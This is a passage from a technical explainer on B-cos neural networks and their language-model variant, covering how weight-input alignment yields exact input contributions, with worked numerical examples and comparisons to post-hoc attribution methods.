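# B-cos networks and B-cos language models: how weight-input alignment gives exact input contributions

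## Why the parts of an ordinary network's input do not add up to its output

A B-cos network is a neural network whose output scores split exactly into contributions from the parts of its input. These parts are pixels for an image classifier and tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design for image classifiers, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. The "cos" in the name is the cosine of the angle between a unit's input and its weights, both of which are lists of numbers. The "B" is an exponent that sets how sharply the unit's output shrinks as the angle grows.

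Both papers call weights and inputs "aligned" when they point in nearly the same direction. This geometric meaning is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

### Neurons, layers and logits

The basic unit of a conventional network, the neuron, takes a list of numbers x (a vector) and holds one weight for each of them. It multiplies every input by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

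w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sum of products is the dot product of the weights w and the input x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. So a neuron can produce a large output because its input points in the direction of its weights, or because one of the two vectors is long.

A layer is a set of neurons with the same input. Their weights form the rows of a matrix W, and the layer computes Wx + b. Two such layers in a row are no more powerful than one, because combining two linear maps gives another linear map, so designers put a nonlinear activation function between them. The best known is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer of a classifier outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

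Training sets the weights and biases. The loss function is high when the model assigns the right answer a low probability. The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight and bias (the gradient), adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. A standard loss depends on the weights only through the outputs they produce.

A single-layer classifier with no bias is easy to explain because each class score is a sum of weight times pixel, so each product is that pixel's contribution. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained such a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nearly all pixels of the digit in an image of a 3 raised the score for "3", and most pixels in an image of a 6 lowered the score for "1". The contributions add up exactly to the score, a property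 called completeness.

### One linear map for every input

Something similar holds for deep networks, perhaps surprisingly. Fix an input x. Each ReLU is now either on, and passes its number unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A two-layer network then computes

f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = [W₂D(x)W₁] x + [W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂]

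Call the first bracket W(x) and the second b(x), and the result is

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

Extra layers only make the products longer. Inputs that activate the same neurons share the same W and b, so the network is piecewise linear. Within each linear region, W(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which software computes in one backward pass. Multiplying it by the input, feature by feature, gives the attribution method Input×Gradient. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) also covers smooth activation functions by replacing each one with its tangent at the current value and counting the tangent's intercept as an additional bias.

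An ordinary network therefore already has an exact linear summary for each input. But W(x)x is hard to use as an explanation because it leaves out b(x) and because W(x) tends to look like noise.

### The missing bias

Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), that shows how large the omission can be. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs zero, so the function outputs 1. The slope there is zero, so the input's contribution is zero and the constant 1 supplies the entire output.

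How much does this matter in real networks? Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, split trained image classifiers into their two parts and tested each part alone. The slides that Wang, Zhou and Bilmes presented with the paper give these accuracies in per cent, for two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 with ten classes, CIFAR-100 with a hundred) and one set of clothing images (FMNIST):

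| Dataset | Full model | W(x)x only | b(x) only | Separate model trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| FMNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the bias part b(x) alone reaches 62.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Unlike a true constant, b(x) can beat guessing because it depends on which neurons are on, which depends on the image. It therefore carries information about the image that is not attributed to any pixel.

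Wang, Zhou and Bilmes divide the bias among the pixels with a rule that passes each layer's bias down to the layer below until it reaches the input, and the resulting contributions sum exactly to b(x). However, they offer three versions of the rule, which produce different maps, so the exact sum does not determine each pixel's share. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the difficulty is one of principle, because a linear model on D inputs has D weights and one bias, and a map with D entries cannot hold D + 1 numbers. The loss is trivial for one linear model, but a deep network has a bias at every neuron. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using running averages, adds implicit biases that they found were often much larger than the explicit ones.

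The blunter remedy is to build the network without biases. Grabska-Barwińska surveyed more than 20 classifiers for ImageNet, the standard large photograph benchmark, and found that deleting the biases from trained models ruined most of those that used batch normalisation. Removing the biases gradually, with further training, worked much better. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance and ResNet-50 more than 99%. For one image of a gazelle, the original ResNet-50 gave a logit of 18.3, but the contributions at its various layers summed to quite different numbers, many of them negative. In the bias-free version, the contributions at every layer summed to the logit, 20.2. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) also trains networks without biases and describes the effect on accuracy as surprisingly minor.

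Completeness is therefore easy to achieve, but it helped little. Grabska-Barwińska's bias-free ResNet-50 gave more accurate signed maps, but the best maps extracted from the network were no better than before, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. The missing bias is not the main reason the maps are hard to read.

### The noisy map

Another problem is that very different contributions can add up to the same score. Suppose a two-pixel input is (1, 1) and its score is 2. The weights (1, 1) produce that score with contributions of 1 and 1, and the weights (101, −99) produce it with contributions of 101 and −99. Both decompositions are exact, and the loss on this input is the same. Other training examples narrow the choice of weights, but an ordinary loss does not favour weights that resemble the input.

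In a deep network, W(x) is a product of many matrices, with a pattern of switches that can change from one input to the next. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, attribute the poor explanations to the highly non-linear way such a network computes its linear map. Wang, Rao and colleagues give examples from text. A conventionally trained language model correctly classified a sentence as not toxic, yet W(x)x gave the word "funny" a negative contribution to that classification. In another sentence, "why" and "smell" stood out, though neither was very relevant. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't measure how good the explanations are in general.

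### Explaining the network after the fact

Most research has left the network unchanged and looked for better ways to score its input features, an approach called post-hoc attribution. Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output. They have trouble with saturation, where the output has levelled off and an important feature has a derivative of zero, as in the one-input function above. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Its scores add up to the difference between the outputs at those two points, but Hesse and colleagues put the number of gradient computations it needs at roughly 20 to 300. Propagation methods such as Layerwise Relevance Propagation pass the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output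 changes. LIME, as *XALIGN* (2026) describes it, fits a simple surrogate model to the results near the input in question, while SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. Shapley sampling estimates these values by adding features in random orders and averaging the change that each one makes.

These methods can satisfy completeness and still give counterintuitive attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both inputs exceed 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither does. The input x₁ therefore matters more at both (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns (10, 6) at the first point and (2.5, 3.5) at the second. Both pairs sum to the output, but the second ranks x₂ higher because most of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The methods also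 disagree with one another. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods for language models can systematically give higher scores to particular words or positions, and that the method whose explanations diverged most from the rest was also the most biased.

A good explanation can mean one that is faithful, reflecting what the model computed, or one that is human-interpretable, meaning a person can make sense of it. W(x) and b(x) together are perfectly faithful but mostly unreadable. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because a map can look convincing while carrying little information about the model. Srinivas and Fleuret cite work on attribution methods whose maps partly reproduce the input image, or barely change when someone randomises the model's parameters. Böhle and colleagues noted in 2022 that improvements in visual quality had often made explanations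 less faithful.

Practice does not yet reflect this distinction. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, at 70.6%, spread over 16 techniques. Of the respondents, 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### Building the explanation into the network

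The alternative is to change the model so that its own arithmetic is readable. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, by which they mean models with explicit decision logic simple enough for a human to follow. They add that no such formulation is known for large language models. A B-cos network with millions of weights does not meet this standard either, but it offers something weaker, an exact summary of each single computation.

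*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that computer vision research should stop concentrating on explanation methods and ask how interpretable the models themselves are. It does not claim that models with built-in interpretability are better. It says that whether the people who rely on a model can understand it "can only be measured, not inferred". If this is right, no argument from architecture can show that B-cos explanations are readable, and researchers have to test them on people.

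The idea of a network whose output is a readable sum predates B-cos. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets, which score each small patch of an image separately and average the scores into a logit. With patches of 33×33 pixels, the correct class was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. The patch scores revealed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for photographs. Because BagNets ignore how the patches are arranged, five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. A conventional deep network scores each patch, so the sum doesn't explain how the pixels inside a patch contribute to its score.

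B-cos networks descend directly from the Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele published in 2021. Each unit in these networks computes a new weight vector w(x) for every input x, scales it to a length of at most 1, and outputs the dot product w(x)·x without adding a bias. The output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it comes close only if w(x) has a length near 1 and points in almost the same direction as x. Training that increases the output therefore turns the weights towards the input, a pressure that ordinary networks lack. The unit cannot copy every input into w(x), because it computes w(x) through a narrow bottleneck with room for only a few patterns. A unit with room for three patterns, trained on 3,072 noisy versions of three MNIST digits, stored the three clean digits.

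These networks matched standard ones on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) combined them with conventional networks for the full ImageNet. There was still no unit that could replace the ordinary neuron in an existing architecture.

Such a unit already existed. In *Decoupled Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) wrote the dot product as ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ and replaced it with a function of the lengths multiplied by a separate function of the angle. They reasoned that the angle tracks differences between classes while length tracks variation within a class, and that a network might do better if it treated the two separately. They wanted faster training, higher accuracy and more resistance to adversarial attacks, and did not use the units to explain anything. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022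 paper that one of the transforms tested in this line of work is equivalent to their own with B = 2.

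## The B-cos unit and why training aligns its weights with the input

The B-cos unit starts from the factorisation of the dot product that Liu and colleagues used:

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues make two changes. They divide the weight vector by its own length, which gives a vector ŵ of length 1, and they raise the absolute cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

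B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B · sgn(cos(x, ŵ))

The last factor is +1 for a positive cosine and −1 for a negative one. Without it, a squared cosine would turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. The designer chooses B before training, and it can be any real number that is at least 1.

Because ŵ·x already equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), one cosine can move out of the power and into a dot product:

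B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · (ŵ·x)

The B-cos unit multiplies an ordinary dot product by a factor between 0 and 1. When B = 1, this factor is always 1, so the unit is linear.

### One unit in numbers

For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) receives the input x = (4, 3). The dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96, and the output is 0.96 × 4.8 = 4.608. The unit's effective weights are 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768). Multiplying each weight by its input gives two contributions of 2.304, which add up to the output.

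The table compares five inputs, all of length 5.

| Input x | Cosine | Linear output | B-cos output | B-cos contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 and 3.2 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.608 | 2.304 and 2.304 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 0 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | −4 | −3.2 | 0 and −3.2 |

No output exceeds 5, the length of the input, and only (3, 4), which points along ŵ, reaches it. In general, the output lies between −‖x‖ and ‖x‖, and it reaches either end only when the input and the weights lie on one line. An ordinary neuron has no such limit, since doubling its weights doubles its output. A B-cos unit divides its weights by their length, so making them longer doesn't change its output.

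The B-cos unit reduces the linear output most when the input is poorly aligned with the weights. Changing the input from (4, 3) to (5, 0) lowers the linear output by 37.5% and the B-cos output by 61%. For the input (−4, 3), a linear unit's contributions are −2.4 and 2.4, which cancel to zero. The B-cos unit multiplies each by a cosine of zero, so both contributions are zero.

For any single input, the unit's output is the dot product of the input with the weight vector |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ, with no added constant. This vector is not the unit's derivative, because the scaling factor also changes with x. Across inputs, the unit is non-linear whenever B is above 1. With the weights above, (4, 0) gives 1.44 and (0, 3) gives 1.92, which add up to 3.36, but (4, 3) gives 4.608. Stacked B-cos layers can therefore compute functions that a single fixed matrix cannot, and the network needs no ReLU between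 them. For each input, the layers still multiply out to one matrix, as the next section shows.

The direction of ŵ is fixed after training, and only the scaling factor depends on the input. The unit is therefore much simpler than the one in the 2021 networks, which computed a new weight vector for every input.

### Why large outputs need aligned weights

An ordinary neuron gives the input (1, 1) the same score with the weights (1, 1) as with (101, −99). A B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 1.414, the maximum for this input, with the first weights and 0.00014 with the second. If training requires large outputs, it therefore moves the weights away from values like (101, −99), whose contributions nearly cancel.

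Böhle and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole network. The length of a unit's input limits its output, so each layer's output has a maximum, and so does the network's. The network reaches its maximum only if every unit does, which requires each unit's weights to align with its input. Training a network to produce large outputs for a set of inputs should therefore turn the weights towards those inputs. Raising B reduces the output of badly aligned units further, so aligning them increases the output more. Böhle and colleagues call this effect alignment pressure. The argument comes from their 2021 paper, in which they claimed that maximising the last layer's output also maximises the outputs of the units in the layers beneath it.

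An illustration in the 2022 paper uses a single unit and points on a plane. Two classification tasks share the same red cluster, but the other class is in a different place in each. At B = 1, the best weight vector defines the boundary between the classes, so it differs between the tasks. As B grows, the best weights in both tasks converge on the direction of the red cluster.

A small calculation shows how a larger B brings the best weight vector closer to the input it should detect. Suppose two inputs have equal length and are 60° apart, and the goal is to make the output for the first exceed the output for the second by as much as possible. (The actual training loss is not exactly this difference, but it pushes the weights in the same directions.) Among weights that give a positive output for the first input, the best one at B = 1 lies 60° from that input, on the side facing away from the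 second. At B = 2 it lies 15° away, and at B = 6 only about 1°. With a large B, an input at a wide angle to the weight already produces almost no output, so turning the weight further from the second input gains little and greatly reduces the output for the first. In this calculation, B = 2 is a compromise, since the second input still shifts the weight noticeably.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, call the resulting weights "angular prototypes". The unit classifies an input as red because the input resembles the weight vector, so a person can learn something about what the unit responds to by looking at its weights. This often doesn't work for a linear classifier, because its weights also have to cancel out distractors, such as the background of a photograph, and so may not look like the object at all.

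### The choice of loss

The argument needs a loss that falls as the correct logit grows. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy (BCE), which turns each logit z into a separate probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and sums a penalty over the classes:

loss = −log p(correct class) − Σ log(1 − p(wrong class))

The loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises and the wrong logits drop. The weights have to align with patterns specific to the correct class to make its logit large without raising the others.

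Before computing the probabilities, the 2022 code adds the same fixed number to every logit. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 this number is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so a network output of zero gives a class a probability of 10%. An output of zero adds only 0.105 to the loss for a wrong class, but 2.3 for the correct class. To raise the correct class to 99%, the network has to output about 6.8 for it. The added number is the same for every class and every image, so unlike the biases of an ordinary network it carries no information about the image.

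Most classifiers instead train with softmax cross-entropy, which produces probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The loss can therefore fall without any logit becoming large, which removes part of the reason for the weights to align. This freedom can also change explanations. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compares two final layers whose weights differ by the same vector for every class, so both give identical probabilities and an identical loss on every image. But the post-hoc method Layerwise Relevance Propagation produced very different maps for the two layers. The maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game, which measures how much of the positive contribution falls on the right tile of a mosaic of images.

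Gairola and colleagues then trained only the final layer on top of frozen networks. BCE gave better-localised explanations than softmax cross-entropy, both for B-cos models and for conventional models explained with post-hoc methods. Alignment pressure can't fully account for this benefit, because the frozen layers were the same under both losses and the conventional models had no B-cos units. Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that BCE stops the final layer from adding a shared pattern to every class.

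BCE does not fully prevent that, however. In the two-input calculation above, for any B above 1, a weight vector pointing almost directly away from the unwanted input separates the pair just as well as one pointing at the wanted input, because large negative outputs also need alignment, in the opposite direction. The 2023 paper found something similar in whole networks. In a B-cos ResNet-18, the border of the image contributed strongly and positively to every class, and the features of the object contributed negatively to all the wrong ones. The contributions still added up correctly and reflected what the network did, but maps that highlight the border of every photograph are of little use to a reader. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again.

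Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets. For their ImageNet models with C classes, they set the target for each wrong class to 1/C instead of 0. Combined with a fixed logit offset of log(1/(C − 1)), this makes zero the best output for a wrong class. Pushing wrong-class outputs far below zero then no longer reduces the loss, and the explanations highlighted the objects again. The change had this effect because alignment pressure alone does not determine which patterns the weights align with.

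### How far the argument goes

The argument shows that training encourages alignment, but not that training reaches the maximum. A useful classifier could not reach it. All the units in a layer receive the same input (or, in an image network, the same patch), so they can all reach their maximum at once only if their weight vectors lie on one line, in which case the layer would detect only one pattern. The same weights are also used for thousands of different images, and no fixed vector points towards all of them.

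In practice, the networks' outputs stay far below their theoretical maximum. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained unit has a cosine close to zero, and raising it to a power shrinks it further. Böhle and colleagues found that signals faded from layer to layer as B grew, until the outputs reached zero and training suffered. They therefore multiplied every layer's output by a fixed constant, about 18 at B = 2 and 100 at B = 2.5, and divided the final output by another constant. For their nine-layer CIFAR-10 network at B = 2, these constants make the maximum logit more than a billion times the length of an image patch, although an output of 6.8 is enough for 99% confidence.

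Training still favors alignment after this rescaling, because the constants are fixed and the network still can't raise a logit by lengthening its weights. This effect weakens as the predicted probability of the correct class, p, rises. The slope of the BCE loss with respect to the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p, so it falls from 0.9 at the start of training to 0.01 when p reaches 99%.

A unit can also produce a large output without being closely aligned with its input, because the output grows with the input's length. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) says that if B is large and the output is not negligible, the cosine must be close to 1, but this is true only relative to the length of the input. The example unit above outputs 36 for the input (100, 0), although the cosine is still 0.6. In a deep network, a layer in which many units respond moderately passes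 a long vector to the next layer, so the network can raise a logit by recruiting more units as well as by improving alignment.

Direct measurements also show that raising B has an uneven effect. In a text classifier, Wang and colleagues found that weights and inputs were generally better aligned at B = 1.5 than at B = 1. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned pairs improved further, but some others were very poorly aligned.

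### Pairs of units

A B-cos network can do without any other non-linearity, but it may still benefit from one. The 2022 paper uses MaxOut, which gives each neuron two B-cos units with separate weights and passes on the larger of the two outputs:

output = max{B-cos(x; w₁), B-cos(x; w₂)}

For any given input, the neuron applies only the weights of the unit with the larger output, so its output is still an exact sum of input contributions. Training still favors alignment, because a large output requires one of the two weight vectors to match the input. A ReLU would also preserve both properties, but Böhle and colleagues found networks with MaxOut much easier to train. They suspect that ReLU neurons "die", meaning that they output zero for every input and stop learning. Using more than two units per neuron brought no further benefit in their initial experiments.

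MaxOut doubles the number of weights, so part of its advantage may come from size. The 2022 paper tests this on ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, a standard image architecture. The B-cos version without MaxOut has 7.9 million parameters and reaches 72.6% accuracy, while the version with MaxOut has 15.8 million and reaches 74.3%. A narrower MaxOut network with 8.0 million parameters reaches 73.2%. At roughly equal size, MaxOut adds about 0.6 percentage points, so most of the 1.7-point gain comes from the additional parameters. The conventional DenseNet-121, also with 7.9 million parameters, reaches 74.4%.

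### What happens as B grows

To measure the effect of the exponent, Böhle and colleagues trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 at seven values of B. It has nine convolutional layers, which apply the same units to every small patch of the image, and every neuron is a MaxOut pair. MaxOut makes the network at B = 1 piecewise linear, like an ordinary ReLU network, instead of entirely linear. They also trained one network at B = 2 without MaxOut.

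| B | Neurons | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MaxOut pairs | 93.5 |
| 1.25 | MaxOut pairs | 93.8 |
| 1.5 | MaxOut pairs | 93.7 |
| 1.75 | MaxOut pairs | 93.7 |
| 2 | MaxOut pairs | 93.2 |
| 2.25 | MaxOut pairs | 92.6 |
| 2.5 | MaxOut pairs | 92.4 |
| 2 | Single units | 91.5 |

Accuracy barely changes up to B = 1.75 and then declines. The best and worst MaxOut networks differ by 1.4 percentage points. For comparison, the paper cites 91.2% for a ResNet-20 and 93.0% for a ResNet-56, so even the plain network is competitive with a small conventional one.

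Localisation, measured by the grid pointing game, rose substantially with B. When plotted as an image, the row of W(x) for the correct class also looked more like the object in the picture, such as a horse or a car, as B increased from 1 to 2.5. This is what the argument predicts. The B = 1 network is a fair baseline because it has the same layers, the same loss and no biases, so its weaker results show that removing the biases and using BCE are not enough to produce the improvement. However, Böhle and colleagues also set the scaling constants separately for each B, so the exponent was not the only thing that varied.

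B can also supply a network's non-linearity. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) varied B in B-cos versions of graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. These networks had no MaxOut, so at B = 1 the functions that update each node were effectively linear, and accuracy suffered on three of four datasets. On NCI1, a collection of compounds screened for activity against lung cancer, the F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) rose from 0.581 at B = 1 to 0.703 at B = 2. The CIFAR-10 networks already got their non-linearity from MaxOut, which is why raising B from 1 to 2 slightly reduced their accuracy instead of improving it.

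Raising B above 2 slightly reduced accuracy on the real-world datasets, but the explanations kept improving. Groß and colleagues tested the explanations on synthetic graphs in which they knew which nodes determined the class, and calculated how often the contributions ranked such a node above an irrelevant one. This happened about 95% of the time at B = 2 and close to 100% at B = 3. They used B = 2 in their main experiments as the best balance between accuracy and explanation quality.

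## How a whole network collapses into one linear map

For any single input, a B-cos unit computes the dot product of that input with one weight vector, |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ. All the units in a layer receive the same input, so their weight vectors form the rows of a matrix. If a_j is the input to layer j, the layer computes

layer_j(a_j) = W_j(a_j) a_j

Each row of W_j(a_j) is one unit's ŵ multiplied by that unit's cosine factor, so the matrix changes with a_j.

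The first layer receives the network's input, so a₁ = x. Its output W₁(x)x is a₂, the input to the second layer, and so on up to the last layer, L:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W₂(a₂) · W₁(x) · x

Once the network has processed x, every a_j is a known list of numbers, so every matrix in the chain is known too. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), with one row for each class:

f(x) = W(x) x

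This is the dynamic linear map, and it is exact. The other parts of the 2022 networks fit into it. A convolutional layer is a matrix that repeats the same weights for every patch of the image, a MaxOut pair supplies the row of whichever unit has the larger output, and the constants that rescale each layer's output only multiply its matrix.

### Two layers in numbers

The input is again x = (4, 3) with B = 2, but the first layer now has two units and the second has one. The second layer receives the first layer's outputs, (4.608, 0.392), a vector of length 4.625.

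| Unit | ŵ | Dot product | Cosine | Output | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.608 | (0.576, 0.768) |
| First layer, unit 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.392 | (0.224, −0.168) |
| Second layer | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.078 | 0.666 | 2.049 | (0.399, 0.533) |

To collapse the two layers, multiply the second layer's effective weights by the matrix of the first:

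- weight for the first input: 0.399 × 0.576 + 0.533 × 0.224 = 0.349
- weight for the second input: 0.399 × 0.768 − 0.533 × 0.168 = 0.217

So W(x) has a single row, (0.349, 0.217). The first input contributes 0.349 × 4 ≈ 1.397 and the second contributes 0.217 × 3 ≈ 0.652 (computed before rounding the weights). These contributions add up to the network's output, 2.049.

This row is valid for (4, 3) and any positive multiple of it, since scaling the input by a positive number leaves every cosine unchanged. It is wrong for other inputs. For (3, 4), it gives 1.917, but the network outputs 1.8 because the cosines are different, which changes the row to (0.216, 0.288).

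### What a bias would do to the sum

Suppose the second unit in the first layer added a bias of 1. The second layer would then receive (4.608, 1.392) and output 3.125. The two inputs would contribute 1.691 and 0.789, a total of 2.480, and the bias would contribute the remaining 0.645. The bias would also change the inputs' contributions, because it alters the cosine in the second layer. In general, a B-cos network with biases computes W(x)x + b(x), like the ordinary networks in the first section, and W(x)x is the whole output only if no layer adds a bias.

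This matters in practice. Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos image classifiers that kept the biases in their normalisation layers, and in some of them b(x) accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes. They therefore removed the biases from their convolutional networks. (Normalisation and attention layers need some adjustments of their own, which a later section covers.)

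The 2022 models add a fixed offset to every logit inside the loss. This offset is not part of f(x), so the contributions do not include it, and it has to be added to their sum before converting that sum to a probability. For the ImageNet models, Böhle and colleagues set it to log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. In one of their illustrations, the network assigns an image separate probabilities of 94.08% for "bunting" and 97.6% for "goldfinch", so the contributions must sum to about 7.4 for the bunting and 8.3 for the goldfinch.

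### Computing a row with one backward pass

Explaining one class takes only one row of W(x), so there is no need to build the full matrix. An image of 224×224 pixels with six numbers per pixel has 301,056 inputs, so W(x) for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have about 301 million entries. To get one row, the computation starts with that class's row in the last layer's matrix and multiplies it by the matrix of each earlier layer in turn, back to the image. Each step produces a single vector instead of a full matrix product.

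Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, already works in this order. The only change is to treat the cosine factors as constants. The code that Böhle and colleagues give for a B-cos layer computes the linear output and the factor |cos|^(B−1) separately and multiplies them at the end, so the factor is easy to freeze at its forward-pass value. With the factors frozen, the network is linear, and the derivative of an output with respect to the input is exactly that output's row of W(x). One forward and one backward pass therefore produce the explanation, whereas the same experiments used 500 altered copies of each image to compute a LIME explanation. *B-cos Networks v2* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues) provides a software package for the later models, in which a single function returns both the prediction and the explanation.

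Freezing the cosines changes the contributions. In the two-layer example, the ordinary derivative is (0.544, −0.042), which gives contributions of 2.176 and −0.127. These also sum to 2.049, because scaling the input of a bias-free B-cos network by a positive number scales its output by the same number, and for any such function the inputs times their derivatives sum to the output. The second input therefore lowers the score under the ordinary derivative but raises it when the cosines are frozen. Both decompositions are exact, so completeness alone can't determine which is the right explanation, a question the next section covers. In a ReLU network without biases, the two calculations agree.

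### Contribution maps and the six-channel encoding

An image has several numbers at each pixel, one per colour channel. A pixel's contribution is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its entry in the row of W(x). The contributions of all the pixels form a contribution map, a grid of positive and negative numbers that add up to the logit. Böhle and colleagues use these maps for all their quantitative tests.

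With the usual red, green and blue channels, this calculation has an awkward consequence. A black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is zero whatever the weights are. A network under pressure to produce large outputs would learn to prefer bright regions, and it could never count the black of a penguin's back directly as evidence for a penguin. B-cos image models therefore represent each pixel with six numbers:

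[r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]

A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and a white one (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six numbers always add up to 3, so every pixel has something for the weights to multiply. The encoding removes the preference for bright over dark pixels but leaves a milder advantage for extreme values over middling ones. This is because the limit on a B-cos unit's output depends on the length of its input vector, which is 1.73 for black and white pixels but 1.22 for a medium grey one.

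The extra channels also let us read a colour from a vector's direction alone. In the usual encoding, the almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0). In the six-channel encoding, the two are about 48° apart. Colour has to be read from direction because alignment pressure turns the weights in W(x) towards the input but, as Böhle and colleagues point out, does not constrain their length.

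### Turning W(x) into a colour picture

The most striking illustrations in the B-cos papers show W(x) itself, as a picture in which an owl or a school bus appears in roughly its own colours on an empty background. Böhle and colleagues produce it in three steps:

1. Keep only the pixels whose contribution to the class is positive.
2. At each of these pixels, rescale the weights for r and 1−r so that they add up to 1, and do the same for green and blue. The first weight of each pair then serves as the amount of red, green or blue.
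3. Make the pixel more opaque the longer its weight vector is, and fully opaque if it is as long as the 99.5th percentile for the image.

Suppose an image has an orange pixel, (1, 0.5, 0), encoded as (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1), and the weights there are (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3). The contribution is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is positive, so the pixel stays. The red pair of weights is 0.2 and 0, the green pair 0.1 and 0.1, and the blue pair 0 and 0.3. After each pair is rescaled to sum to 1, the first weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, which is orange again. The weight vector's length is 0.39, so if the 99.5th percentile were 0.5, the pixel would be 77% opaque.

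The colours therefore come from the weights, not from a masked copy of the photograph. If an owl appears in the picture, the effective weights resemble an owl. Checking the arithmetic of a decision still requires the contribution map, because the picture leaves out everything that counted against the class, and its opacity shows the length of each pixel's weight vector rather than how much the pixel contributed.

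The published pictures are also favourable cases. The supplement to the 2022 paper shows the three most confident images for each of the 48 classes with the most confident predictions. Even among these, the weights for some gondolas and golf carts align with the background as well as the object. Böhle and colleagues say this is to be expected, because the training doesn't require the network to use only the object. The pictures also depend on the architecture. Böhle and colleagues found grid patterns in the explanations of ResNets, which they attribute to the way these networks reduce the resolution of the image, and sparser explanations in vision transformers. They take such differences as further evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. A viewer who didn't know what caused the grid could easily mistake it for something in the photograph.

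### Explaining a neuron inside the network

The derivation also works for intermediate layers. If the multiplication stops at layer l, each row of the resulting matrix maps the input to the output of one neuron in that layer. In the two-layer example, the inputs contribute 0.896 and −0.504 to the second hidden unit, and these contributions add up to its output of 0.392.

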